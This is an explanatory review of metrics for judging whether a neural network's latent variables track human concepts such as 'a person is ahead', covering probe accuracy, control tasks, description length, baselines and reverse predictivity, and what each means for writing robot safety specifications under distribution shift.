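# Metrics for how well a latent variable matches a human concept

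## Latents, concepts and what a safety specification needs from them

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers before it produces an output. Researchers often report that one of these numbers, or a combination of them, stands for something a person would recognise, such as the state of a game board, the sentiment of a product review, or the presence of a person in front of a robot. Several kinds of metric test such reports. They come from machine learning and neuroscience and take different inputs, and a high score on one can accompany a low score on another. These differences matter most when someone wants to write a safety rule in terms of a number inside the network.

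### Encoders, latents and probes

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model computes internally from its input. It may be a single coordinate, a small group of coordinates or a direction in the space of coordinates. The representation of an input is the full vector of latents that a model, or one of its layers, assigns to it, and the encoder is the part of the model that produces this vector. A human concept is a property of the world that people can name and label, such as "a person is ahead".

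A world model encodes observations into latents and predicts how these change under actions. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the version that robots use for safe control. An encoder maps an observation, such as a camera frame, to a latent vector z. A dynamics model takes z and a proposed action and predicts the next latent vector. A small classifier then scores each vector as safe or unsafe. Before the robot moves, its controller can use these predictions to check whether driving forward would stay safe for several steps.

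An encoder discards much of its camera input, and the training objective largely determines what remains. Kim (2026) argues in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that this is not a defect in itself, because a latent state is good when it preserves what its role requires, and extra detail can interfere. But latent states are often trained for a role other than safety. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories of observations can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe.

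To find out whether a frozen model's latents retain a concept, researchers train a probe, which is a simple predictor of the concept's value from those latents. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the input is a camera image, and the concept is the robot's position on a floor plan. A readout function g maps the network's internal state to that position, and it should give the same answer as a person who looks at the room and marks the plan. They require g to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear ones, because a complicated g could compute the position itself, and its success would then show little about the network.

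### Why a safety rule needs an inner variable

The rule "never move when a person is ahead" can be written in logic as "at every moment, if a person is ahead, the speed is zero". Wheel sensors measure speed, but no sensor directly measures whether a person is ahead. Researchers in formal verification have long recognized this difficulty. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked what the specification could even be for a car's module that distinguishes humans from other objects.

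*CAMUS* (2019), which proposes using simulators to help specify perception systems, explains why defining a person in terms of pixels fails. Any grid of values between 0 and 255 is technically an image, but few such grids make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do. Extracting the pedestrians from an image without mistakes would already solve the problem that the specification was meant to help with.

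So the rule has to refer to something between the pixels and the world, in practice often a readout from latents. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) offers a small logical language for writing such rules. One of its sample rules requires the classifier to answer "truck" or "car" if the image contains the concepts "metallic" and "wheels" but not "ears". In robotics, *AnySafe* (2025) explains that a fixed constraint is usually defined by a failure set, which contains all latent vectors for which a classifier outputs zero or less. The controller has to keep the robot out of that set.

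Rules of this kind fail when the latents do not separate the cases that the rule separates. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, call the set of world states that share one latent value a fiber. Suppose a fiber contains one state in which driving forward is safe and another in which it is not. Any filter that sees only the latent and the action makes the same decision in both states, so it is wrong about one of them, and a better classifier on the same latent cannot fix this. The filter can still avoid every accident by refusing the action in both states, but the robot then often stands still when it could safely move. In their visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels mixed safe and unsafe cases least and led to the fewest needless refusals. A second encoder can recover information that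 the first one dropped, but not information that the camera never recorded.

Kim and colleagues show on a real robot arm that a safety filter can fail when its world model lacks the relevant input. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. When the world model received colour and infrared images, the filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. With colour images alone, it failed 85% of the time, because temperature is hard to judge from colour until the wax has visibly melted.

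*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the most ambitious use of such rules, a programme called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. For each state and action, a world model gives a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. A safety specification states precisely which outcomes a system must avoid or bring about, and assigns each combination of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1. A verifier computes or bounds that value and provides evidence that others can check, ideally a proof. The system qualifies if the value lies in a range people have declared permissible.

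Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The middle of their scale includes a kind that uses logic at the top level and neural components underneath to bind human concepts to physical states. The robot's rule is of this kind, and "person ahead" is the concept it binds. A proof about the rule assumes that the binding is correct. If the readout responds to vests, the verifier's proof can be valid even though the robot stops for vests rather than people.

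Some safety specifications depend less on the readout. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes formalise safety for a whole vehicle even when they cannot define correct object detection. A rule against collisions, for example, can refer to bodies in a simulator. This helps at the design stage, but a robot in operation has only its sensors, and something must still classify their output as "person" or "no person". Better proof tools do not solve this problem. In the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a programme in this area funded by the British research agency ARIA, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

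### Five claims about a latent and a concept

The claim that a model "represents" a person ahead may mean any of the following, ordered by how useful each would be to a safety specification.

1. The concept is readable: a simple probe can recover it from the latents.
2. One latent is dedicated to it.
3. The representation is organised around it, so that frames with a person lie closer to one another than to frames without.
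4. The model uses it: a change to the latent changes what the model predicts or does.
5. A fixed readout of it stays correct when the data change.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between information that a system carries, information that it carries in a usable format, and information that it actually uses. Signals from the retina, for example, carry the identity of an object, but a linear decoder cannot extract it until the brain has processed them further. They classify probing and comparisons of similarity between stimuli as tests of usable format. Decoding cannot establish use, they argue, because a state may hold relevant information in a convenient form without affecting behaviour. Some authors therefore include use in their definition of representation. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a part of a model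 represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

A well-known experiment, described by Li and colleagues, provides evidence for the first four claims. Researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activity followed the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The concept can therefore be read from one latent, and the network uses that latent. The experiment did not test whether the same neuron would follow the mood of other kinds of text, such as a letter to a hospital.

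A later claim on the list can hold when earlier ones do not. A robot's monitor could correctly read "person ahead" at every site from a combination of forty latents, even if none is dedicated to people and all are irrelevant to the model's own predictions. Conversely, a latent can be readable, dedicated and in use throughout the training data but fail at a new site. Evidence for the first four claims, most often probe accuracy, therefore does not establish the fifth.

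### The tracking claim

A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which somebody trained or tested a system and the data it meets in use. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that shifts will occur, partly because powerful AI itself creates situations without precedent. The fifth claim, the tracking claim, says that a fixed readout of a latent stays within a stated error of the concept across a stated set of conditions, shifted ones included. As a formula:

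for every e in E: Pₑ( |g(z) − c| > τ ) ≤ δ

Here c is the concept's true value, g(z) is the readout's value, and Pₑ is the probability in environment e. In each environment on the list, the readout's error may exceed the tolerance τ in at most a fraction δ of cases.

E is the declared set of environments, and an environment is a probability distribution over situations, such as those in a warehouse by day, the same warehouse at night, or a building site where half the crew aren't wearing their vests. The formula reduces to an ordinary error rate if E contains only the training environment, and no readout will pass if E covers every image a camera could record. Li and colleagues call a readout that works only in part of the world a "local" world model, and they suspect that general-purpose systems will offer nothing broader. The people who know where the robot will work have to write E down,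 and someone has to notice when the robot leaves it. A bound for unsampled environments also needs assumptions about how they differ from the sampled ones.

Engineers may fit the readout g however they like, provided they freeze it before introducing the new environments. Refitting g at each site shows only that the concept is readable at each site, which is a weaker result. The tolerance τ depends on the concept. If the concept and the readout both take only the values 0 and 1, any τ between 0 and 1 turns the formula into a limit on wrong answers. For "distance to the nearest person", τ might be 30 centimetres, and whoever sets it has to know how fast the robot brakes.

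The error share δ is the most political of the four. At ten frames a second, a δ of 0.001 permits an average of 36 wrong frames an hour. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the robot can do to a person in those frames and on who bears the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues want such risk criteria to come from collective deliberation. Ammann likewise treats the acceptable level of risk as a choice that the people it affects must see as legitimate, and lists how to make that choice as an open problem.

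If E is chosen carelessly, a useless readout can satisfy the formula. For example, if people appear in one frame out of a thousand, a readout that always outputs "no person" is wrong in only 0.1% of frames and meets a δ of 0.001. Including environments in which a person is always present fixes this, as does setting separate limits for misses and false alarms. Mootz and colleagues take the second approach, using δ to limit the fraction of dangerous actions that the filter accepts.

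### Where the true value comes from

The formula needs a value of c to compare with the readout. A simulator can supply one because it records where everything is. The experiments in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) took their failure labels from a simulator. *CAMUS* includes the simulator in the property to verify, so the parameters that place a pedestrian in the scene also define what a pedestrian is. The resulting guarantee covers pedestrians as that simulator renders them. The value of c can also come from a sensor that the deployed model lacks. Kim and colleagues labelled the wax as overheated whenever its average brightness in the infrared image passed a threshold.

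For people in ordinary camera images, the reference is usually a human label. The orchard robot in *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) needed something very close to "a person is ahead", and its developers sorted images by hand into three classes: a person in the space the robot could drive through, a person elsewhere, and no person. Their classifier did badly in field tests. It made 2 detections in 300 images for people outside the drivable space, and the developers turned to other methods.

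Human labels depend on a definition, and the definition of a person in traffic is less precise than it seems. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), written with safety certification in mind, cites a dictionary that defines "pedestrian" as "a person going on foot" and "person" as "human", which doesn't clarify the concept. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in labelling guides for driving data. A common rule counts anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian and anyone with both feet on the vehicle as a rider, but in many images the feet aren't visible. Another rule can settle that case, but no finite set of rules covers everything, and a longer guide leads to more mistakes because annotators can't remember it.

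Schwirten and colleagues measure the disagreement with a score that runs from 0 to 1:

α = 1 − γ · 2 · | yes / (yes + no) − ½ |

Annotators are asked whether an object is a human being. γ is the share who give a definite answer, and the ambiguity score α is 1 if none of them do. If six of ten say yes, two say no and two cannot tell, γ is 0.8, the share of yes among definite answers is 0.75, and α is 0.6. When the researchers removed the most ambiguous cases from the test data, their pedestrian detectors scored better on every measure. But ambiguous cases are disproportionately partly hidden people, whom a robot can still hit. Testing a readout only on clear cases therefore leaves out some of the frames the safety rule is meant to cover.

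A shift can also bring in cases nobody considered when writing the guide, such as a worker in the cab of a parked digger, a shop mannequin on a trolley or a visitor behind a glass wall. If people have not decided whether such a frame counts as "person ahead", c has no value there, and the formula neither holds nor fails. More labels from the same guide will not settle the question, so someone has to either extend the concept, for instance by counting every doubtful case as a person and accepting the extra stops, or remove those situations from E and protect people there by other means.

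### A person and a vest

Suppose a robot's camera shows a person ahead in exactly half of its frames. At the site where engineers collected the training data, nearly everyone wears a high-visibility vest. In 98% of the frames there, a person and a vest are either both present or both absent. The other 2% show a person without a vest or a vest without a person. The robot then moves to a new site, where all four combinations of person and vest are equally common.

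| What the frame shows | Probability in training | Probability at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Person and vest | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Person, no vest | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Vest, no person | 0.01 | 0.25 |

People and vests are each as common at the new site as before, but the two are no longer correlated. A vest is a spurious correlate of a person, meaning a property that is correlated with the concept in the training data but may not be elsewhere.

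Clothing can improve or worsen how well real cars detect pedestrians. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove three cars with automatic emergency braking towards an adult-sized dummy at 25 miles an hour in the dark. A Honda and a Mazda did not slow down at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, like those on roadworkers' clothes. A Subaru avoided the dummy in all but one of its runs across all outfits. In night tests by the motoring organisation AAA, high-visibility clothing had effects ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*.

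The imaginary robot's model has two latents of interest. At both sites, latent A is 1 when a person is ahead and 0 otherwise, and latent B is 1 when a vest is in view and 0 otherwise. The engineers do not know which is which. They have the training frames, each labeled for whether a person is ahead, and the values of A and B.

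## Probe accuracy and the baselines that give it meaning

The engineers with latents A and B would normally start by training a probe. They freeze the model so its latents cannot change during the test, run every labelled frame through it, and store each frame's latents with its label. They fit a predictor to some of these pairs. The predictor is usually linear, meaning that it outputs "person" whenever a weighted sum of the latents exceeds a threshold. Some teams instead fit a small neural network with one or two hidden layers, because a model may encode a concept in a way that no weighted sum can recover. Finally, the engineers score the predictor on frames they held back.

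The choice of test frames affects the measured accuracy. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a random split puts near copies in both the training and test sets, and the probe can score well by memorizing the training frames. Splitting by recording or by day avoids this. Careful teams also set aside a separate portion of the data for choosing settings, such as the penalty on large weights, and use the test frames only once.

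### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and R²

Accuracy is the share of test frames for which the probe's output is right. When people are rare, the readout that always outputs "no person" scores almost perfectly on it. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates for the two kinds of frame:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (share of "person" frames it gets right + share of "no person" frames it gets right)

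On this measure, a probe that always gives the same output scores 50%, the same as a coin flip. Good accuracy can hide a weak signal in practice, as it did with the wax-melting robot.

For a concept with a numerical value, such as the distance to the nearest person, the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of the concept)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1. A probe that always outputs the average distance has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R². R² measures error relative to the variance of the distances, so it does not show whether the errors are small enough for a given use. If distances on a site have a standard deviation of 4 metres, a probe with an R² of 0.88 has a typical error of about 1.4 metres. A probe with a typical error of 30 centimetres would need an R² above 0.994.

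Latent B responds to the vest, so using it to detect people gives the right answer in 98% of the training frames and 50% of the frames at the new site. Latent A gives the right answer in every frame in both sets. Balanced accuracy is the same as accuracy here because people appear in half the frames of each set.

With scores of 100% and 98%, the engineers would choose A, but real latents are rarely that accurate. Suppose A is wrong in a random 5% of frames, perhaps because of poor lighting. A probe fitted to both latents will then follow B whenever the two disagree, because B is more reliable in the training data. The probe scores 98% on held-out frames from the training site and 50% at the new site, although A alone would have scored 95% at both. The held-out frames don't reveal this failure because the people in them wear vests too.

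A probe accuracy of 98% is hard to interpret without a comparison. Researchers have proposed several comparisons since 2019, mostly in studies of language models, and each helps prevent a different misreading of a high score.

### When the probe does the work itself

A flexible probe with enough data can memorise its answers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on a real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech from the latents of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe has to memorise which word has which tag.

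A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the network could have reached most of its score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points while lowering accuracy very little. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points ahead of its second on accuracy but 5.4 points behind on selectivity, possibly because a probe can identify individual words more easily from the first layer.

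Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will work when patched back into a model. Early states work more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. The real probes score higher than this control by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

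*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser, which makes the task a poor imitation of language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe predict random labels. A representation that makes words easy to tell apart also helps a probe with random tags, which makes low selectivity hard to interpret.

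High selectivity would not help the robot's engineers much either. Latent B would pass this test easily, because a threshold on a single latent has almost no capacity to memorise, and the vest is in the frame and the model does encode it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the length of a message. A sender has the latents and the labels, and a receiver has only the latents. The sender uses a probe to compress the labels into as few bits as possible. Each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A confident correct prediction therefore takes almost no bits, and a fifty-fifty guess takes one. The receiver also needs the probe, so the probe's complexity adds to the message length.

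One way to charge for the probe is to send its weights, each with only as much precision as it needs. The other way, called online coding, never sends the weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both sides train the same probe on them and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything so far and continue:

total bits = bits for the first block + Σ over later blocks of −log₂ p(labels in the block | latents, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

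If a probe can learn a concept from a few examples, the message is short. On Hewitt and Liang's tasks, with latents from ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for parts of speech and 91.9% for random tags. The message lengths differed much more, at 85 kilobits for parts of speech and 470 for random tags. In the embedding layer below, random tags had the higher accuracy, 96.3% against 93.7%, but also the longer message, 267 kilobits against 163. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on that layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of them, while message length ranked them correctly in all ten.

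In the vest example, describing the labels with latent B takes about 0.14 bits per training frame, or 1,400 bits for 10,000 frames. A perfect latent A takes almost none, so description length separates the two more clearly than accuracies of 98% and 100% do. But if A is wrong 5% of the time, it takes 0.29 bits per frame, and B gives the shorter description. Description length measures how strong and simple a regularity is in the available data, and vests on a building site are a strong and simple one.

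### What the latents add to what was already available

An encrypted battle plan contains all the information in the original, but an enemy without the key can do nothing with it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from this gap in classical information theory, which ignores the cost of extracting information. It first fixes a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones, and then asks how much an input X helps the best of them to predict Y:

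I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log p(Y) that any predictor in V achieves given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest value without X. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a suitable V, it reduces to R² times the variance of Y, so the R² of a linear probe is a kind of usable information.

The definition makes an old argument about probes more precise. The encoder computes the latents from camera pixels, so the pixels contain everything about a person that the latents contain, which raises the question of what it means for the network to have found the concept. *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* points out that computation can create usable information, although it can never create mutual information. The encoder turns pixels from which a linear probe gets little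 information about a person into latents from which it gets a lot. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may also hold much total information about a variable in such a nonlinear form that a limited predictor can use little of it.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which is negative when the predictor would have done better to ignore the input. A well-fitted probe on latent B gains about 0.97 bits on each ordinary training frame and loses about 4.6 bits on each frame with an unvested person or an empty vest. Engineers who sort their frames by this number would find these unusual frames at the bottom and might guess what they have in common.

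Conditional probing measures the usable information in the latents beyond a chosen baseline. Hewitt's blog post *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* describes this as excluding any knowledge that the baseline can explain. In the procedure from *Conditional probing* (2021), a researcher trains one probe on the baseline, with zeros in place of the latents, and another on the baseline and the latents together. The second probe's improvement over the first is the latents' contribution. An older practice was to train separate probes on the baseline and the latents and subtract the scores, but this penalises latents for lacking something that the baseline already supplies.

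Suppose the engineers use a vest detector as the baseline. In the training data, knowing whether there is a vest leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty about "person". Latent A removes all of it and latent B removes none. Conditional probing therefore shows, without any frames from the new site, that B adds no information about "person" beyond the vest detector, but only if someone thought to test for vests. At the new site, a vest is no evidence of a person, so a full bit of uncertainty remains, and A removes it. A's measured contribution is about seven times as large as in training, although A has not changed.

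### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, deals with such changes by placing each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that anyone can reach from a declared set of simple inputs. The ceiling is the best score from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

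A U of 0 means that the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and a U of 1 means that it recovers everything the input contains. For yes-or-no concepts, accuracy takes the place of R². With "is there a vest?" as the only simple input, and on the assumption that a person ahead is always visible to the camera, the example gives:

| | Floor | Ceiling | Accuracy of A | U of A | Accuracy of B | U of B |
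|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training site | 0.98 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |
| New site | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

U is the same at both sites for each latent, as one would want. In practice, though, the training-site figures would be unreliable. With 1,000 test frames, an accuracy of 98% has a standard error of 0.44 points, more than a fifth of the headroom. The engineers would need many more frames of people without vests to trust the result.

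Headroom disappears if simple inputs are enough to identify the concept, as on a site where everybody always wears a vest, because the floor then rises to the ceiling. It also disappears if the full input stops showing the concept, as in thick fog, which lowers the ceiling to the floor. In both cases, a probe score is no evidence that the model recognises people. The remedy is more varied data in the first case and a better sensor in the second.

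Garg tested the method on a task with exact reference points. Small transformers, with up to 794,000 parameters, learned to pool the results of 32 simulated studies into one estimate. The model was given each study's result and its sampling variance, which reflects the limited number of subjects. The studies' true effects also varied, and the model had to infer by how much from the scatter of the results. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on both kinds of variation. The simple inputs were the sampling variances. Garg then shifted the data so that the median share of total variance due to sampling noise rose from 0.31 to 0.71.

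| Largest model | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered (U) | 0.78 | 0.82 |

R² drops because the shifted data contain less information about the target, and the model still recovers about the same share of what is left. With linear probes throughout, the contribution of the latents fell from 0.58 to 0.31 while the headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the latents captured about 94% of the headroom in both cases. Conditional probing without a ceiling would have shown only the fall in contribution, which could be mistaken for damage to the representation.

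A steady U should give a safety engineer only limited comfort, because the tracking claim bounds the error itself, and the models' prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold under the shift. A robot that recovers 82% of the little information available in fog can still hit someone. A steady U also doesn't show that one frozen readout stayed within a fixed tolerance, because the reference points move with the data. The engineer does learn where the fault lies, and so whether to spend money on the camera or the encoder.

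Outside a simulator, researchers have to estimate both reference points, and underestimating either one inflates U. The choice of simple inputs also matters, so Garg recommends declaring them before looking at any probe scores and, where no single choice is obvious, reporting results for a series of increasingly rich ones.

### What floors did to published claims

In the same study, Garg re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent. For three of them, Garg computed the floors from counts of short runs of letters or words in the text, without using a language model. The fourth concerns Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs to one's own colour. Garg computed its floor from a record of who placed each disc and when, ignoring flips. The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board. For the other three claims the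 ceiling is unknown, and Garg set it to 1, which can lower a positive U but not raise it.

| What the probe reads | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (R²) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty (accuracy, linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares as own, opponent's or empty (accuracy, linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
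| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gender of a chatbot's user (accuracy) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

The spelling of a place name carries a lot of information about where in the world the place is, but the large Llama-2 model used here clearly adds more. Within New York City, the names often contain a borough or a street number, and the probe's score is within the margin of error of the floor. The smaller model's score of 0.22 is below the floor.

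The Othello results depend on how one labels the discs. With black and white labels, a linear probe does worse than a baseline that uses a record of who placed each disc and ignores flips, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model works out the flips. With labels relative to the player whose turn it is, a linear probe recovers nearly all the information that flips add to that record. The results also depend on the baseline. A nonlinear probe for black and white achieves 72% of the possible improvement over a baseline that uses only the move number and the square's position, but 45% of the possible improvement over the disc-placement baseline.

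The study of user attributes used role-played conversations written to reveal the user's age, gender, education or social status. A simple word count, which serves as the floor, gets 92% to 98% of these right, and every probe that the original study used to read the attributes falls within the floor's margin of error. The models may still represent their users, but these conversations can't be used to test that because their wording already gives away the answer. The headroom is too small for the U of 0.27 for gender to mean much, so Garg relies on the direct comparison with the floor instead.

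The robot's engineers could build such a baseline in an afternoon by training a classifier on the number of fluorescent pixels, the time of day and the robot's place on the site, without using the world model. If that classifier reaches 97%, a probe score of 98% is weak evidence that the world model recognises people. The baseline only accounts for shortcuts that somebody listed, so it can miss others.

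### Why random networks pass the test

Another baseline is an untrained network. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embedding layer with random ones and probed for parts of speech again. First-layer accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why the drop should be small and propose further measurements.

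A random feature is a fixed function of the input with randomly drawn settings, for instance a wave of random direction and frequency. Many concepts are equal to a weighted average over infinitely many such features. A network with d random features offers a random sample of them, and a linear probe can use the corresponding sample average as its estimate. As in an opinion poll, the error shrinks as the sample grows:

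expected squared error ≤ K² · M² / d

K is an upper limit on the size of any feature, and M measures how complicated the concept is when built from these features. For any concept with a finite M, enough random features will bring the error below any chosen level, but this argument doesn't determine how many are enough. "Person ahead" is a very complicated function of pixels, so its M could be enormous, and we would need an experiment to find out whether a few hundred random features are enough.

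Kutluozen and colleagues first ran a simulation with two underlying numbers, which they passed through 256 random waves and then through a neural network. Once an untrained network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both numbers from it almost perfectly. At 1,024 units, R² was 1.000 for an untrained network, for a trained one, and for one trained with a penalty on large weights. But the two numbers accounted for only about 20% of the variation in the untrained network's latents, compared with 78% for the trained network and 99% for the one trained with the penalty.

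### Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration

That percentage is called reverse predictivity. An ordinary probe predicts the factors from the latents, and reverse predictivity turns the regression round. With z for the representation, z̄ for its average and ẑ(c) for the best linear prediction of z from the factors c, the formula is

R²_rev = 1 − E‖z − ẑ(c)‖² / E‖z − z̄‖²

Suppose a representation holds twelve factors exactly, in twelve coordinates, and has 200 other coordinates that vary just as much but are unrelated to the factors. A linear probe recovers the factors with an R² of 1, but reverse predictivity is 12/212, or about 0.06.

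A low value can have an innocent cause, because a few factors cannot account for all the variation in a representation that varies in hundreds of directions. The prediction ẑ(c) varies in at most r directions, where r is the number of linearly independent factors. No r directions contain more variance than the first r principal components, which are the directions in which the representation varies most. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along these components, in decreasing order, the ceiling is

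C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

and the ratio R²_rev / C_r allows a fairer comparison between models.

Spectral concentration measures whether the factors occupy the leading principal components. It is reverse predictivity computed on the first r components after each is rescaled to the same variance. The result is the average share of each leading component that is a linear function of the factors.

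Kutluozen and colleagues applied these measures to DINOv3, a widely used image encoder from Meta. They drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, an underwater world and a Western one. Each scene had four people and two animals, whose twelve position coordinates the researchers knew exactly. A linear probe recovered the positions from the encoder's summary vector for the whole image with an average R² of 0.88. With random weights in the same architecture, the probe's R² was 0.33, or 0.66 once the researchers tuned its penalty for those weights. Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the trained encoder and 0.02 for the random one. In the underwater style, the trained encoder reached 35% of the ceiling of 0.61, and the random one reached 5%. Spectral concentration was 0.26 for the trained encoder and 0.03 for the random one.

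Training therefore had a much larger effect than the probe scores suggest, but the positions are far from the main source of variation in the representation. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, probe R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse predictivity fell from 0.26 to 0.17, so the positions became easier to decode but accounted for a smaller share of the variation. A general-purpose encoder has many other things to represent, so this small share is hardly a defect.

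For a safety rule, these measures help show whether the representation is organised around a concept, but they are much weaker evidence that a readout will keep working. A robot can have a reliable "person ahead" readout that accounts for only 1% of the variance in its latents. A high value doesn't guarantee reliability either. In the vest example, "person" accounts for 92% of the variance of latent B at the training site but none at the new site.

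### Correlation and calibrated values

The researchers' other test addresses the tracking claim more directly. They fitted a probe to scenes in one style and applied it to scenes in the other, this time with latents averaged over patches of the image. The correlation between the probe's output and the true position was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. With random weights, it was 0.51 within a style and 0.23 across styles. So some of what the probe found holds up under a thorough change in appearance, and much of that is due to training.

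Even a correlation higher than 0.65 would be an odd basis for a safety rule, because correlation ignores scale and offset, while a rule with a threshold needs the readout to give the right value. A readout that triples every distance has a correlation of 1 with the true distance, but its R² is −28 if true distances average 5 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If a robot uses this readout and is supposed to stop when a person is closer than 2 metres, a person 1 metre away registers as 3 metres away and the robot drives on.

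The problem occurs in the cartoon scenes. With the encoder's summary vector, the correlations across styles were 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other, and R² without recalibration was as low as −58.8, which corresponds to a typical error of more than 2 on a coordinate that runs from 0 to 1. The error was this large even though the researchers had centred each style's latents on their own average, which removes a constant offset. After they rescaled the probe's output using half the scenes in the new style, R² rose to 0.16 and 0.31. Kutluozen and colleagues consider the uncalibrated R² meaningless as a measure of what the encoder represents, since the scale of the latents differs between styles. That is fair for their purpose, but a robot that arrives at a new site has only the uncalibrated readout. Rescaling it would require labelled frames from that site and would amount to refitting,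 and under the tracking claim the readout can't be refitted.

### What the reverse measures miss

Kutluozen and colleagues present high scores on their diagnostics as necessary but not sufficient for a representation to be mainly a linear image of the chosen factors. On dSprites, a standard set of simple shapes on a plain background, DINOv3 had a reverse predictivity of 0.61 with random weights and 0.09 after training. A few simple factors can account for much of the pixel variation in such pictures, so an untrained encoder that stays close to its input scores well without having learned anything. Across three benchmarks and two encoders, encoding the same factors differently reversed the comparison between trained and random weights in two of the six cases. The researchers warn against using reverse predictivity to rank encoders.

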